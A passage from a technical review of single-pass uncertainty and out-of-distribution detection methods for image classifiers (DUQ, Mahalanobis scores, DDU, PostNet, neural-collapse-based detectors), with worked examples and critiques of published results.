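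The penalty slows training. An epoch took 103 seconds, compared with 27 without the penalty and 21 for a softmax network. Predictions took about 25% longer than with the softmax network.

DUQ has only one score for both kinds of uncertainty. In the two-class example, suppose the features are the two coordinates and the centroids are the class means, (0, 0) and (4, 0). The midpoint (2, 0) and the point (0, 2) are both two units from their nearest centroid, so DUQ gives them the same uncertainty. But the midpoint could belong to either class, while (0, 2) belongs to the first with a probability of 99.97%.

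### Why DUQ struggles with many classes

Mukhoti and colleagues left DUQ out of their CIFAR-100 tests because its loss did not converge. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, suggests that the gradient penalty may be the cause, and uses spectral normalization instead. With carefully chosen settings, DUQ then trained successfully, but its AUROC for house numbers was 0.887 with a standard deviation of 0.063, compared with 0.896 and 0.016 for DDU, the density method described below.

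The loss may be part of the problem. Differentiating it with respect to squared distance shows that the pull towards the correct centroid is constant, while each wrong centroid pushes with K/(1 − K) times that strength. If an untrained network gives every class a kernel value K of 0.5, the wrong classes together push 9 times as hard as the correct one pulls with 10 classes, and 99 times as hard with 100. The pushes partly cancel if they point in different directions, but the imbalance still grows with the number of classes.

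With more classes, each centroid also has fewer examples to average. At a momentum of 0.99, a centroid mainly reflects the last 100 batches. At 128 images per batch, those batches contain about 1,280 images of each class if there are 10 classes, but only about 13 if there are 1,000.

*CertainNet* (2021), which adapts DUQ to object detection, also reports instability. To counter this, it changes the momentum during training, keeps the centroids among the training examples, and stops outliers from moving them.

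### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, showed that one can add a distance score to an existing softmax network. They calculate the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. The uncertainty is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

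M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

This measures each deviation relative to the normal spread in its direction. A deviation of 2 units adds 1 to the score in a direction with a variance of 4, and 16 in a direction with a variance of 0.25.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by noting that if each class's features follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are far from normal, so its success doesn't show that the features fit the model. Their better evidence is that assigning images to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

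For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the score separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for softmax confidence. Two additions raised it to 0.991. One combines scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation examples. The other shifts each image slightly in the direction that improves its score, which requires a gradient calculation and a second forward pass, so the version with the best results is not a single-pass estimator.

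### Subtracting the background

The plain Mahalanobis score does much worse when the novel inputs resemble the training data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the problem to feature directions that carry no information about novelty. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images were unusually distant only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The many remaining directions contributed about the same amount for both sets of images, and their sum obscured the difference in the first 120.

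Suppose a novel input is 4 standard deviations from the class mean in one direction and typical in 100 others. The one unusual direction adds 16 to the score. The other 100 add about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the increase due to novelty is barely larger than the ordinary variation between familiar inputs.

The relative Mahalanobis score takes the distance to each class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. In directions where the classes do not differ, the two distances nearly cancel. The change requires no retraining.

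| Familiar and novel data | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Known bacteria, unknown bacteria | 0.665 | 0.531 | 0.690 |

On the bacteria task, the plain score also got worse as the classifier improved. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% while the plain score's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

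However, the subtraction can hide the same novelty that feature collapse does. In the two-class example, the Gaussian fitted to all the data has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 5 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. For (0, 4), the plain score is 16 and the background distance is 0.8 + 16 = 16.8, so the relative score is −0.8, the same as for a class mean (0 − 0.8). The features still contain the second coordinate, but the subtraction cancels its effect because the classes do not differ there. The point (−4, 0) still has a high relative score of 8.8. The relative score therefore suits novel inputs that differ from the known classes in the same ways that those classes differ from one another, but it can miss others that the plain score would detect.

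*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead. This raised the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC from 0.688 to 0.798 across four tests with a ResNet-18 and novel images similar to the training data. It also improved the relative score, so the adjustment provides some benefit beyond that of the relative score alone.

### Density for novelty, entropy for ambiguity

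DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty), by Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the softmax layer and adds a density:

1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization.
2. Run the training data through it once more. For each class, calculate the features' mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and the share π_c of the training data that belongs to the class.
3. For a new input with features z, calculate the feature density q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the density of a normal distribution. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty.
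4. If the density is high enough, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty. If it is too low, ignore the softmax output.

DDU also makes two small changes to the feature extractor so that it discards less information. In a standard ResNet, some shortcut connections use only one pixel from each block of four, and DDU averages all four instead. It also uses leaky ReLUs.

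In the two-class example, the method gives these results (natural logarithms for density, bits for entropy):

| Input | Softmax confidence | Softmax entropy | Log density | Log density if x₂ is discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean (0, 0) | 99.97% | 0.004 | −2.5 | −1.6 |
| Midpoint (2, 0) | 50% | 1 | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| Novel point (0, 4) | 99.97% | 0.004 | −10.5 | −1.6 |

A threshold at a log density of −7.1 would flag roughly 1% of familiar inputs and also (0, 4). It would not flag the midpoint, which is then marked as ambiguous by its entropy. If the feature extractor has discarded x₂, as in the last column, (0, 4) has the same log density as the class mean.

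The Gaussians could also supply the class probabilities, replacing the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because fitting the overall distribution of features as well as possible generally doesn't give the best boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians were almost as accurate as softmax (95.9% compared with 96.0%), but their calibration error was higher (0.041 compared with 0.023).

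### Does the split work?

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the split with active learning, in which a model selects the examples that an expert should label next. Labelling a new kind of input is useful, whereas an ambiguous input stays ambiguous after labelling. Their pool had 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting examples by feature density brought the classifier to 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while selecting by softmax entropy never brought it much above 50%. DUQ and SNGP also did much worse than DDU, which is good evidence that feature density can separate new inputs from ambiguous ones in cases where the DUQ and SNGP scores cannot.

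Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST to check that only epistemic uncertainty falls as data are added, but this experiment is less convincing. Average entropy stayed between 0.66 and 0.83, while average log density rose from about −270 trillion to −1,279. Much of that rise is probably a numerical problem. 1% of the data is only about 120 images per class, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for the 512 features of a ResNet-18. The estimated variance is therefore zero or close to it in some directions, so even a familiar test image can get an extremely low density. The log densities are also hard to compare across the three networks, because each network has different features and rescaling the features is enough to change the densities.

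DDU also provides no rule for combining its log density and entropy. The ideal deferral score in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* adds the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the expected loss, but DDU's two numbers have different units, and log density has no natural zero. Anyone who wants a single ranking of cases has to choose how to weight them.

### Are regularized features the main ingredient?

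Mukhoti and colleagues argue that DUQ and SNGP perform well because of their constraints on the feature extractor, and that an elaborate output layer is unnecessary. In their ablations, they vary the network and the score. The table shows the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. VGG-16 has no residual connections.

| Network | House numbers, softmax entropy | House numbers, density | CIFAR-100, softmax entropy | CIFAR-100, density |
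|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.858 | 0.893 | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| VGG-16, normalized | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.827 | 0.864 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.894 | 0.909 |
| Wide ResNet, normalized | 0.941 | 0.979 | 0.900 | 0.913 |

SNGP scored 0.940 and 0.911 on the same two tasks, and DUQ scored 0.937 and 0.859. The table supports the claim about output layers because, even without spectral normalization, a density fitted after training beat SNGP on house numbers and nearly matched it on CIFAR-100.

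The evidence about regularized features is weaker. Normalization raised the wide ResNet's density score by 0.018 on house numbers and 0.004 on CIFAR-100, and barely changed VGG-16's. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections matter more. But the wide ResNet is a better classifier, with 96.0% accuracy compared with 93.6%, and it outscores VGG-16 by even more when the score is softmax entropy. If collapse were VGG-16's main weakness, using density instead of entropy should have helped it less than it helped the ResNet, but without normalization it helped VGG-16 more.

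Normalization mattered more when the wide ResNet was trained on CIFAR-100 and the novel images came from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Without normalization, density had an AUROC of 0.781, worse than softmax entropy's 0.815. Normalization raised density's AUROC to 0.831. When the novel images were house numbers, density scored 0.875 with or without normalization.

Mukhoti and colleagues also tried a single covariance matrix for all classes, as in the Mahalanobis score. Separate matrices for each class worked better on every pair of datasets, including ImageNet, except when the novel images were house numbers, where the single matrix did better.

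### Prototypes, flows and neighbours

LDU (Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty), by Franchi and colleagues, avoids the bi-Lipschitz constraint. On their street-scene segmentation task, where a network labels every pixel, the constraint lowered the standard accuracy measure from 68.9% to 54.0%. LDU instead compares the features with learned vectors called prototypes, which need not correspond to classes, and passes the similarities to the output layer. Extra losses keep the prototypes apart and make the features depend on several of them. A small additional network learns to predict the size of the classifier's error.

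With 128 prototypes, LDU separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.872. Franchi and colleagues measured 0.845 for both DUQ and SNGP and 0.820 for DDU. Mukhoti and colleagues report a much higher 0.979 for DDU. The networks Franchi and colleagues used were only about 88% accurate, so the two studies do not show how the methods compare on well-trained networks.

LDU's score is also a prediction of error learned from familiar inputs, and that training doesn't guarantee that the score rises with distance. On the two moons dataset, it was high only between the classes until Franchi and colleagues trained it further on artificial outliers.

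PostNet, a method from 2020, uses normalizing flows where DDU uses Gaussians. A flow is an invertible network that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one, so densities can be calculated exactly. PostNet trains one flow per class together with the feature extractor, and multiplies each density by the number of training examples in the class. The result acts as a count of supporting examples, and PostNet adds 1 to the count for each class. Counts of 49 cats and 49 dogs give the same 50/50 prediction as counts of zero, but with much more support.

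PostNet splits the two uncertainties elegantly, but it performed poorly on ImageNet in Hofman and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. It was worse than an ordinary single network at avoiding errors, and among the worst methods at detecting very unfamiliar images. Fitting a more flexible density after training does not reliably help either. When Ren and colleagues fitted flows to CIFAR-100 features, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.749 to 0.761 with the plain density, but fell from 0.810 to 0.783 with the relative density.

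Nearest-neighbour scores don't assume that a class has a particular shape. If a class forms two tight clusters at −3 and 3, a single Gaussian peaks at 0, where there are no data, whereas a nearest-neighbour score treats 0 as unfamiliar because the closest training features are far away. Using the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with k above 1, prevents one stray example from making the area around it seem familiar. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* proposes a related method, NUQ, which weights the stored training features by their distance from the new input. NUQ and DDU performed almost identically, with AUROCs of 0.897 and 0.896 on house numbers and 0.923 and 0.921 on LSUN, a set of scene photographs.

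Gillis and Trappenberg describe another approach, orthonormal certificates, which learns a varied set of functions that are close to zero on the training data. A value far from zero signals a novel input.

### Training and storage

| Method | Changes to training | Stored besides the feature extractor and any softmax layer |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | New output layer and loss, gradient penalty | A centroid and a weight matrix per class |
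| Mahalanobis | None | A mean per class and one covariance matrix |
| Relative Mahalanobis | None | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance matrix |
| DDU | Spectral normalization and small changes to the network | A mean, a covariance matrix and a frequency per class |
| LDU | Prototype layer and extra losses | The prototypes and a small error predictor |
| PostNet | Flows trained with the feature extractor | A flow and an example count per class |
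| Nearest neighbours | None | The training features, or a sample of them |

Like nearest-neighbour scores, the Mahalanobis scores and DDU need one extra pass through the training data. For LDU, Franchi and colleagues measured about 7% more training time on segmentation and no increase in prediction time.

DDU's separate covariance matrices take a lot of memory and computation when there are many classes. With a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, each matrix has about 4.2 million entries. The matrices for ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore hold 4.2 billion numbers, or about 17 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Storing the features of all 1.28 million training images takes only about 10.5 gigabytes, and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes takes 17 megabytes. Calculating the density for one image with separate matrices also requires about 4 billion multiplications, roughly as many as the ResNet-50's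 forward pass. Exploiting the symmetry of the matrices halves both their storage and the number of multiplications.

ImageNet also has only about 1,280 training images per class, fewer than the number of features. A covariance matrix estimated from one class's images therefore has zero variance in hundreds of directions and can't be inverted unless one adds variance to it. The density then depends heavily on how much one adds. A shared matrix avoids this problem because it is estimated from all the classes together.

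Willette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty*, studied the extreme case of one or five examples per class. They trained a second network on many small classification tasks to predict a covariance matrix from a few examples. On photographs from unseen classes, their method had a calibration error 15 to 18 percentage points lower than a version of DDU adapted to the same tasks. Their method also lowers confidence far from the class means, so better covariance matrices may account for only part of the improvement.

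## Does neural collapse help or hurt the detection of novel inputs?

Neural collapse packs the training features of each class into a tight cluster. This makes novel inputs easier to detect if their features fall outside the clusters, but harder if the network discards what distinguishes them from training inputs and maps them into a cluster. Neural collapse describes only the features of training inputs, so it doesn't determine where those of novel inputs fall.

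### The four properties

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It appears late in training, when the network already classifies every training example correctly but further training still reduces the loss. Let h be the features of a training input from class c, μ_c the mean features of that class, and μ_G the mean over all classes. The output layer has weights w_c and an offset b_c for each of the K classes. As training continues:

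1. Variation within classes vanishes. The covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_W, approaches 0, so h approaches μ_c.
2. The class means spread out symmetrically. The vectors μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1).
3. The output weights line up with the class means, so w_c/‖w_c‖ − (μ_c − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖ approaches 0.
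4. The classifier picks the nearest class mean. The class with the largest w_c·h + b_c becomes the class with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle, 120° apart as seen from the centre. With ten classes, each pair of means is about 96° apart. This arrangement, a simplex equiangular tight frame, occupies K − 1 dimensions for K classes, so a fully collapsed ResNet-18 with ten classes would use only nine of its 512 feature dimensions.

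The usual measure of the first property, NC1, compares the spread within classes to the spread between them. It is the trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺ divided by K, where Σ_B is the covariance of the class means and ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse. Lower values mean stronger collapse. Real networks usually approach the four properties without reaching them.

### Neural collapse without feature collapse

Neural collapse concerns only training inputs of the same class, whereas feature collapse can also affect novel inputs. Either can occur without the other.

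In the two-class example, the classes differ only in x₁, and the novel point (0, 4) differs from the first class mean only in x₂. Suppose every training point lies on its own class's side of the boundary and has an x₂ between −3.5 and 3.5.

| Features | Neural collapse | Features of (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | No, x₁ varies within each class | Same as the first class mean |
| 0 if x₁ is below 2, otherwise 4 | Yes | Same as the first class |
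| The same number, plus the amount by which x₂ falls outside −3.5 to 3.5 | Yes | Different, because the second feature is 0.5 |

The last two extractors treat the training data identically, but one ignores x₂ everywhere and the other ignores it only over the range of the training data. Neural collapse leads to feature collapse when a network makes the members of a class alike by ignoring some property of the input everywhere, and a novel input differs from the class only in that property.

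Neural collapse places the features of novel inputs near a class mean when those inputs are close to the training data. If the extractor stretches distances by a factor of at most L₂, an input at distance d from a fully collapsed training input has features within L₂d of the mean for that training input's class. Complete neural collapse also rules out the bi-Lipschitz condition, because it gives different training inputs of the same class identical features.

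### Tight clusters leave empty space

The argument that neural collapse helps is that it packs the features of familiar inputs close together, which leaves room for novel inputs to stand apart. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) make this argument precise in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*. Suppose a novelty score has a standard deviation of σ on familiar inputs and averages Δ higher on novel inputs, and the threshold is halfway between the two averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction 4σ²/Δ² of familiar inputs exceed the threshold. This bound is 4% if σ is a tenth of Δ, and 0.04% if σ is a hundredth of Δ.

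They conclude that the risk of detection errors vanishes as σ shrinks, but the proof bounds only false alarms on familiar inputs, not misses, where novel inputs fall below the threshold. The proof also assumes that the gap Δ remains as σ shrinks. Feature collapse would shrink both, so the argument depends on where the network places novel inputs in feature space.

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, propose that they become orthogonal to the class means. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and followed the angle between each class mean and the mean feature vector of a novel dataset, either CIFAR-100 or house numbers. The cosines fell to low values during training. Their score uses this pattern:

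NECO(x) = ‖P h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

P projects the features onto the main directions of variation in the training data. A feature vector with a component of length 4 along these directions and 3 outside them has a total length of 5, so its score is 4/5 = 0.8. A low score indicates that the input is novel.

Novel features can be orthogonal to the class direction on average even if none of them is individually. Suppose the first coordinate is the class direction, and half the novel features are (3, 1) and half are (−3, 1). Their mean is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the class direction, yet each feature has a NECO score of 0.95. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Peng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.957 for NECO on textures, compared with 0.804 for softmax confidence. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, NECO reached 0.694 and softmax confidence 0.883. NECO did worse than softmax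 confidence on five of the seven novel datasets.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use the output weights as reference points instead. The first and third properties together imply that h − μ_G approaches a multiple of w_c, so a familiar input should point in the same direction as the weights of its predicted class. Their detector, NCI, adds a term for the size of the features:

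score = ‖w_c‖ cos(w_c, h − μ_G) + α‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute values and α is a tuned constant. This time a low score signals novelty. The pattern appears well before collapse is complete. After 50 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the detector separated house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.913 for softmax confidence.

Liu and Qin justify the size term by arguing that class means must be far from the origin to spread out, whereas nothing pushes novel features outward. The geometry alone doesn't support this, because halving every feature vector preserves all four properties of neural collapse. However, the term has some empirical support. In the ImageNet tests in *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), NCI's AUROC, averaged over three networks and five novel datasets, was 0.839 without the size term and 0.852 with it, compared with 0.808 for softmax confidence.

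Kim and Yoon's own detector, MahaVar, computes the variance of an input's squared distances to all the class means and adds it, suitably weighted, to the usual Mahalanobis score. With ten fully collapsed classes, a familiar input is at squared distance 0 from its own class mean and at the same squared distance D from the other nine, so the variance is 0.09D². A feature vector orthogonal to all the centred class means is equally far from all of them, so the variance is 0.

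The variance is a weak signal by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.599 on ImageNet, but adding it raised the AUROC of the best earlier Mahalanobis score from 0.878 to 0.886. The gain was about 0.012 on the two networks with more features than classes and 0.003 on a vision transformer with 768 features for 1,000 classes. The theory predicts a smaller gain on the transformer because a full simplex of 1,000 class means needs 999 dimensions, but this comparison covers only three networks. Kim and Yoon also checked the subspace pattern behind NECO more widely. In all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes, familiar inputs had on average a larger share of their squared length in the class subspace than novel inputs did.

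### Does strengthening collapse improve detection?

These detectors use the collapse that ordinary training produces. Haas, Yolland and Rabus strengthened the collapse with L2 normalization, which divides each feature vector by its length during training, and reported better detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) repeated the comparison in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, using a VGG-17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Normalization lowered NC1 from 0.579 to 0.393. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of novel images accepted fell from 68.9% to 65.1%, and accuracy barely changed.

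Their main proposal is to vary the degree of collapse across layers. A penalty keeps features apart in the encoder, the main body of the network. The encoder feeds a projector, two layers whose weights are fixed in the simplex arrangement to encourage collapse. Novelty detection uses the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The last column of the table gives the error of a new classifier trained to recognize the novel classes from each set of features.

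| VGG-17 features | NC1 | Novel images accepted | Error on novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2.175 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| Projector | 0.393 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 94.9% | 49.5% |

Novel images are easier to detect from the projector's output than from the encoder's, but the encoder's output retains more information about what the image shows. The projector's loss of detail may not matter in a system that only has to pass novel cases to a human.

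Harun and colleagues conclude that stronger collapse improves detection, but some of their other results don't fit that pattern. The ordinary network is more collapsed than the encoder and accepts more novel images. A projector with one layer instead of two had a slightly lower NC1, 0.375, yet accepted 87.4% of novel images. With a small vision transformer, the new method reduced the share of novel images accepted from 90.2% to 83.2%, even though NC1 rose. The normalization test is the cleanest evidence that collapse helps, and its effect was under four percentage points.

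### Singular covariances and lost directions

Collapse can also damage a score such as the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by variances that collapse drives towards zero. If the variance in one direction is 0.000001, a deviation of only 0.01 adds 100 to the score. Adding 0.00001 to every variance, to make the matrix safe to invert, reduces this to about 9.

This can also affect familiar test inputs, because their features collapse less than those of the training inputs used to estimate the covariance. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) found an extreme form of this gap in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and keeps only a small sample of the old data. The features of the stored examples collapsed strongly, so their covariance missed directions in which other examples of the same classes still varied.

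They also give a theory of how novel features fade. Once the output weights line up with the class means, the gradient of the loss changes features only within the class subspace. Outside it, weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights, is the only remaining influence. For a class whose mean features lie entirely outside the subspace, the mean after t further steps is

μ(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ μ(0)

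where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. In one of their CIFAR-100 set-ups, η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0001, so the mean takes about 69,000 steps to halve. The 200 epochs they spend on the first task amount to about 16,000 steps, so under these settings little of the signal would disappear.

Even after a complete loss, a distance score could still flag novel inputs, because a feature vector at the centre of the class means is equally far from each mean. NECO would be affected more, because the spread that remains in the novel features lies within the class subspace. Differences between novel classes would also disappear, which is consistent with the projector's poor results on those classes.

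### The CenterLoss experiment

The most direct evidence that neural collapse hurts detection comes from *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026). Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a training penalty on the distance between each feature vector and its class centre, then calculated Mahalanobis distances on features rescaled to length 1. A small calibration network combined the distance with two other signals to produce the final score.

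| Novel images | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss | Five runs with CenterLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.916 | 0.937 | 0.923 ± 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 subset | 0.896 | 0.908 | 0.893 ± 0.004 |
| Random noise | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.985 ± 0.021 |
| Average | 0.937 | 0.948 | 0.934 ± 0.009 |

Each of the first two columns of AUROCs comes from a single training run. The average without CenterLoss is only slightly above 0.945, the best of the five runs with it, so chance could account for much of the difference.

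Ray trained the calibration network on 5,000 house-number images and on random noise, then tested the detector on other house numbers and more noise. Those AUROCs therefore measure how well the detector recognizes the kinds of novelty used in calibration. Ray did not use the CIFAR-100 subset for calibration, and the result on that subset without CenterLoss is almost four standard deviations above the five-run mean. This is the best evidence in the experiment, but it comes from a single run.

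The AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.916 to 0.922 when they were left out of the calibration data. Ray's text reports a fall to 0.891, but that is the figure for CIFAR-100. Ray suggests that CenterLoss narrows the space between classes or distorts the covariance matrix, and tests neither explanation. CenterLoss encourages only the first of the four properties, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the full symmetric arrangement.

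### Blindness to simple images

Peng and colleagues blame neural collapse for a stranger failure, in which detectors that cope with subtle novelty miss very simple images. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and measured these AUROCs:

| Score | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.994 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Energy | 0.998 | 0.714 | 0.728 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.434 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
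| Nearest neighbours | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.897 |
| D-KNN | 0.993 | 0.934 | 0.917 |

The D-KNN paper argues that collapse concentrates the variance in a few main directions, which then dominate any distance. In this network, these directions held about 490 times as much variance as all the other, minor directions combined, so a digit that deviates only in the minor directions would look familiar. To correct this, D-KNN calculates nearest-neighbour distances separately in the main and minor directions, rescales each by its normal spread on familiar data, and averages them.

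The improvement over ordinary nearest neighbours fits this explanation, but the Mahalanobis result does not. The Mahalanobis score adjusts for the variance in each direction, so the main directions cannot dominate it. Yet it did worst of all and tended to rank digits as more familiar than the network's own test images. This may be because digits produce small features overall, with small deviations in every direction. Energy's near-perfect result is consistent with this, since small features tend to give low logits.

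The pattern across networks also fits the theory poorly. Peng and colleagues say that larger networks come closer to full neural collapse than ResNet-18 does. But the nearest-neighbour score detected digits worst on ResNet-18, with an AUROC of 0.879, and almost perfectly on DenseNet-101, with 0.986. Some combinations of score and network do miss novel inputs, but the evidence that neural collapse is the cause is weak.

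### Using an earlier layer

If the final features have collapsed too far, an earlier layer of the same network may still hold the missing differences. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, use measures of neural collapse to find such a layer in a trained network:

1. At each layer, divide the total variance within classes by the total variance of the features. A ratio below 0.2 counts as collapsed.
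2. At each layer, measure how accurately one can classify validation images by choosing the nearest class mean.
3. Take the most accurate layer that has not collapsed, or combine two if the ratio is very close to the cutoff.
4. Compress that layer's output, which can contain over 100,000 numbers, by reducing its channels and its pixel positions separately.
5. Fit a Gaussian to each class for novelty detection, as in DDU, and a new linear classifier for the predictions.

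The method doesn't require retraining the network, and it also works without residual connections. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed the drop below 0.2 until the last layer. Without normalization, the drop came earlier, but several layers before it were already about as accurate as the final one. An earlier layer of an ordinary network can therefore resemble the final features of a normalized network by both measures.

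When networks trained on Dirty-MNIST were tested on detecting images of clothing, using features from an earlier layer raised VGG-16's AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00. ResNet-18 scored 0.99 with its ordinary final features, with spectral normalization and with an earlier layer, so its results can't be used to rank the three. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier cut a wide ResNet's calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005 but lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 95.8%. Jimenez and Katzfuss did not test novelty detection on CIFAR-10 or any harder pair of datasets.

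The selection rule also uses variation among familiar inputs as a measure of sensitivity to novel ones. If the class means in the two-class example were 3 units apart, the features from the extractor that keeps only x₁ would have a within-class variance of 1 and a total variance of 3.25. The ratio would be 0.31, well above the cutoff, but the extractor would still map (0, 4) to the same feature as the first class mean.

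### How far the two cases conflict

Some of the disagreement is about scores. In Kim and Yoon's tests on CIFAR-100, the plain Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.669. Rescaling the same trained network's features to length 1 before calculating the distances raised it to 0.828. The degree of neural collapse was the same in both cases, and the gain was more than ten times the effect that Ray attributes to CenterLoss. A poor Mahalanobis result on collapsed features is therefore not good evidence that the features have lost the information needed to detect novel inputs.

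The advice about which layer to use conflicts more directly. Harun and colleagues detect novelty better in the more collapsed layer, while Jimenez and Katzfuss choose a less collapsed one. Both choices could be right for their own score, because energy depends on the logits, which benefit from widely separated classes, whereas a Gaussian density needs enough variation within each class to estimate a covariance matrix.

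The kind of novelty also matters. An image of an unknown object may fall between the clusters however tight they are. A familiar object photographed with a faulty sensor may differ from its class only in ways that the network has learned to ignore, and tightening the clusters would then make detection harder. None of these studies separates these effects, which would require training the same network to several degrees of collapse, repeating each run, and applying energy, distance and density scores to both kinds of novel image.

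## Which differences between inputs should a network keep?

A good classifier predicts the same class when an object moves, the light changes or the background is different, so it makes sense for the network to discard these differences. A distance-preserving feature extractor, however, has to keep all of them. The training labels are not enough to determine which differences to keep, because they only indicate what separates the known classes, and a novel input may differ in some other way.

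### Pixel distance and meaning

The usual distance between two images is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. For example, each image might be a row of eight pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the model might be trained on bars two pixels wide.

| Row | Description | Distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Two-pixel bar | 0 |
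| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Same bar, shifted | 2 |
| 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Same bar, grey background | 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Three-pixel bar, an unknown object | 1 |

The unknown object is closer to the original in pixel distance than either harmless variation is. Similarly, a few cells of an unknown type in a tissue slide can change the pixels less than a brighter lamp does. A detector that relies on pixel distance will tend to miss meaningful novelty that barely changes the pixels.

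A bi-Lipschitz feature extractor can correct the order only by distorting distances. Its features for the shifted bar are at least 2L₁ from the original's, and those for the three-pixel bar, the unknown object, are at most L₂ away. For the three-pixel bar to be ten times as far away as the shifted bar, L₂/L₁ must be at least 20. But at a ratio of 20, the bi-Lipschitz condition guarantees that a novel input ranks above a familiar one only if the novel input is more than 20 times as far from the training data in pixels. This guarantee weakens as the features become less sensitive to harmless changes.

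### The case for approximate preservation

Liu and colleagues define distance awareness for a "suitable" metric, one that reflects meaning, but spectral normalization controls Euclidean distance. They answer this objection with a proposition that, in essence, relates the two distances for each pair of inputs. Let r be the pair's meaningful distance divided by its pixel distance. If the features preserve the pixel distance within the factors L₁ and L₂, they preserve the meaningful distance within the factors L₁/r and L₂/r.

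But r varies from pair to pair. Suppose the shifted bar is at a meaningful distance of 0.1 from the original and the three-pixel bar is at a distance of 1, so that r is 0.05 for the first pair and 1 for the second. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the lower and upper factors are 10 and 40 for the shift, and 0.5 and 2 for the change of width. A guarantee that covers both pairs must allow factors from 0.5 to 40, which raises the distortion from 4 to 80. If the shift does not change the meaning at all, r is zero and there is no finite upper factor.

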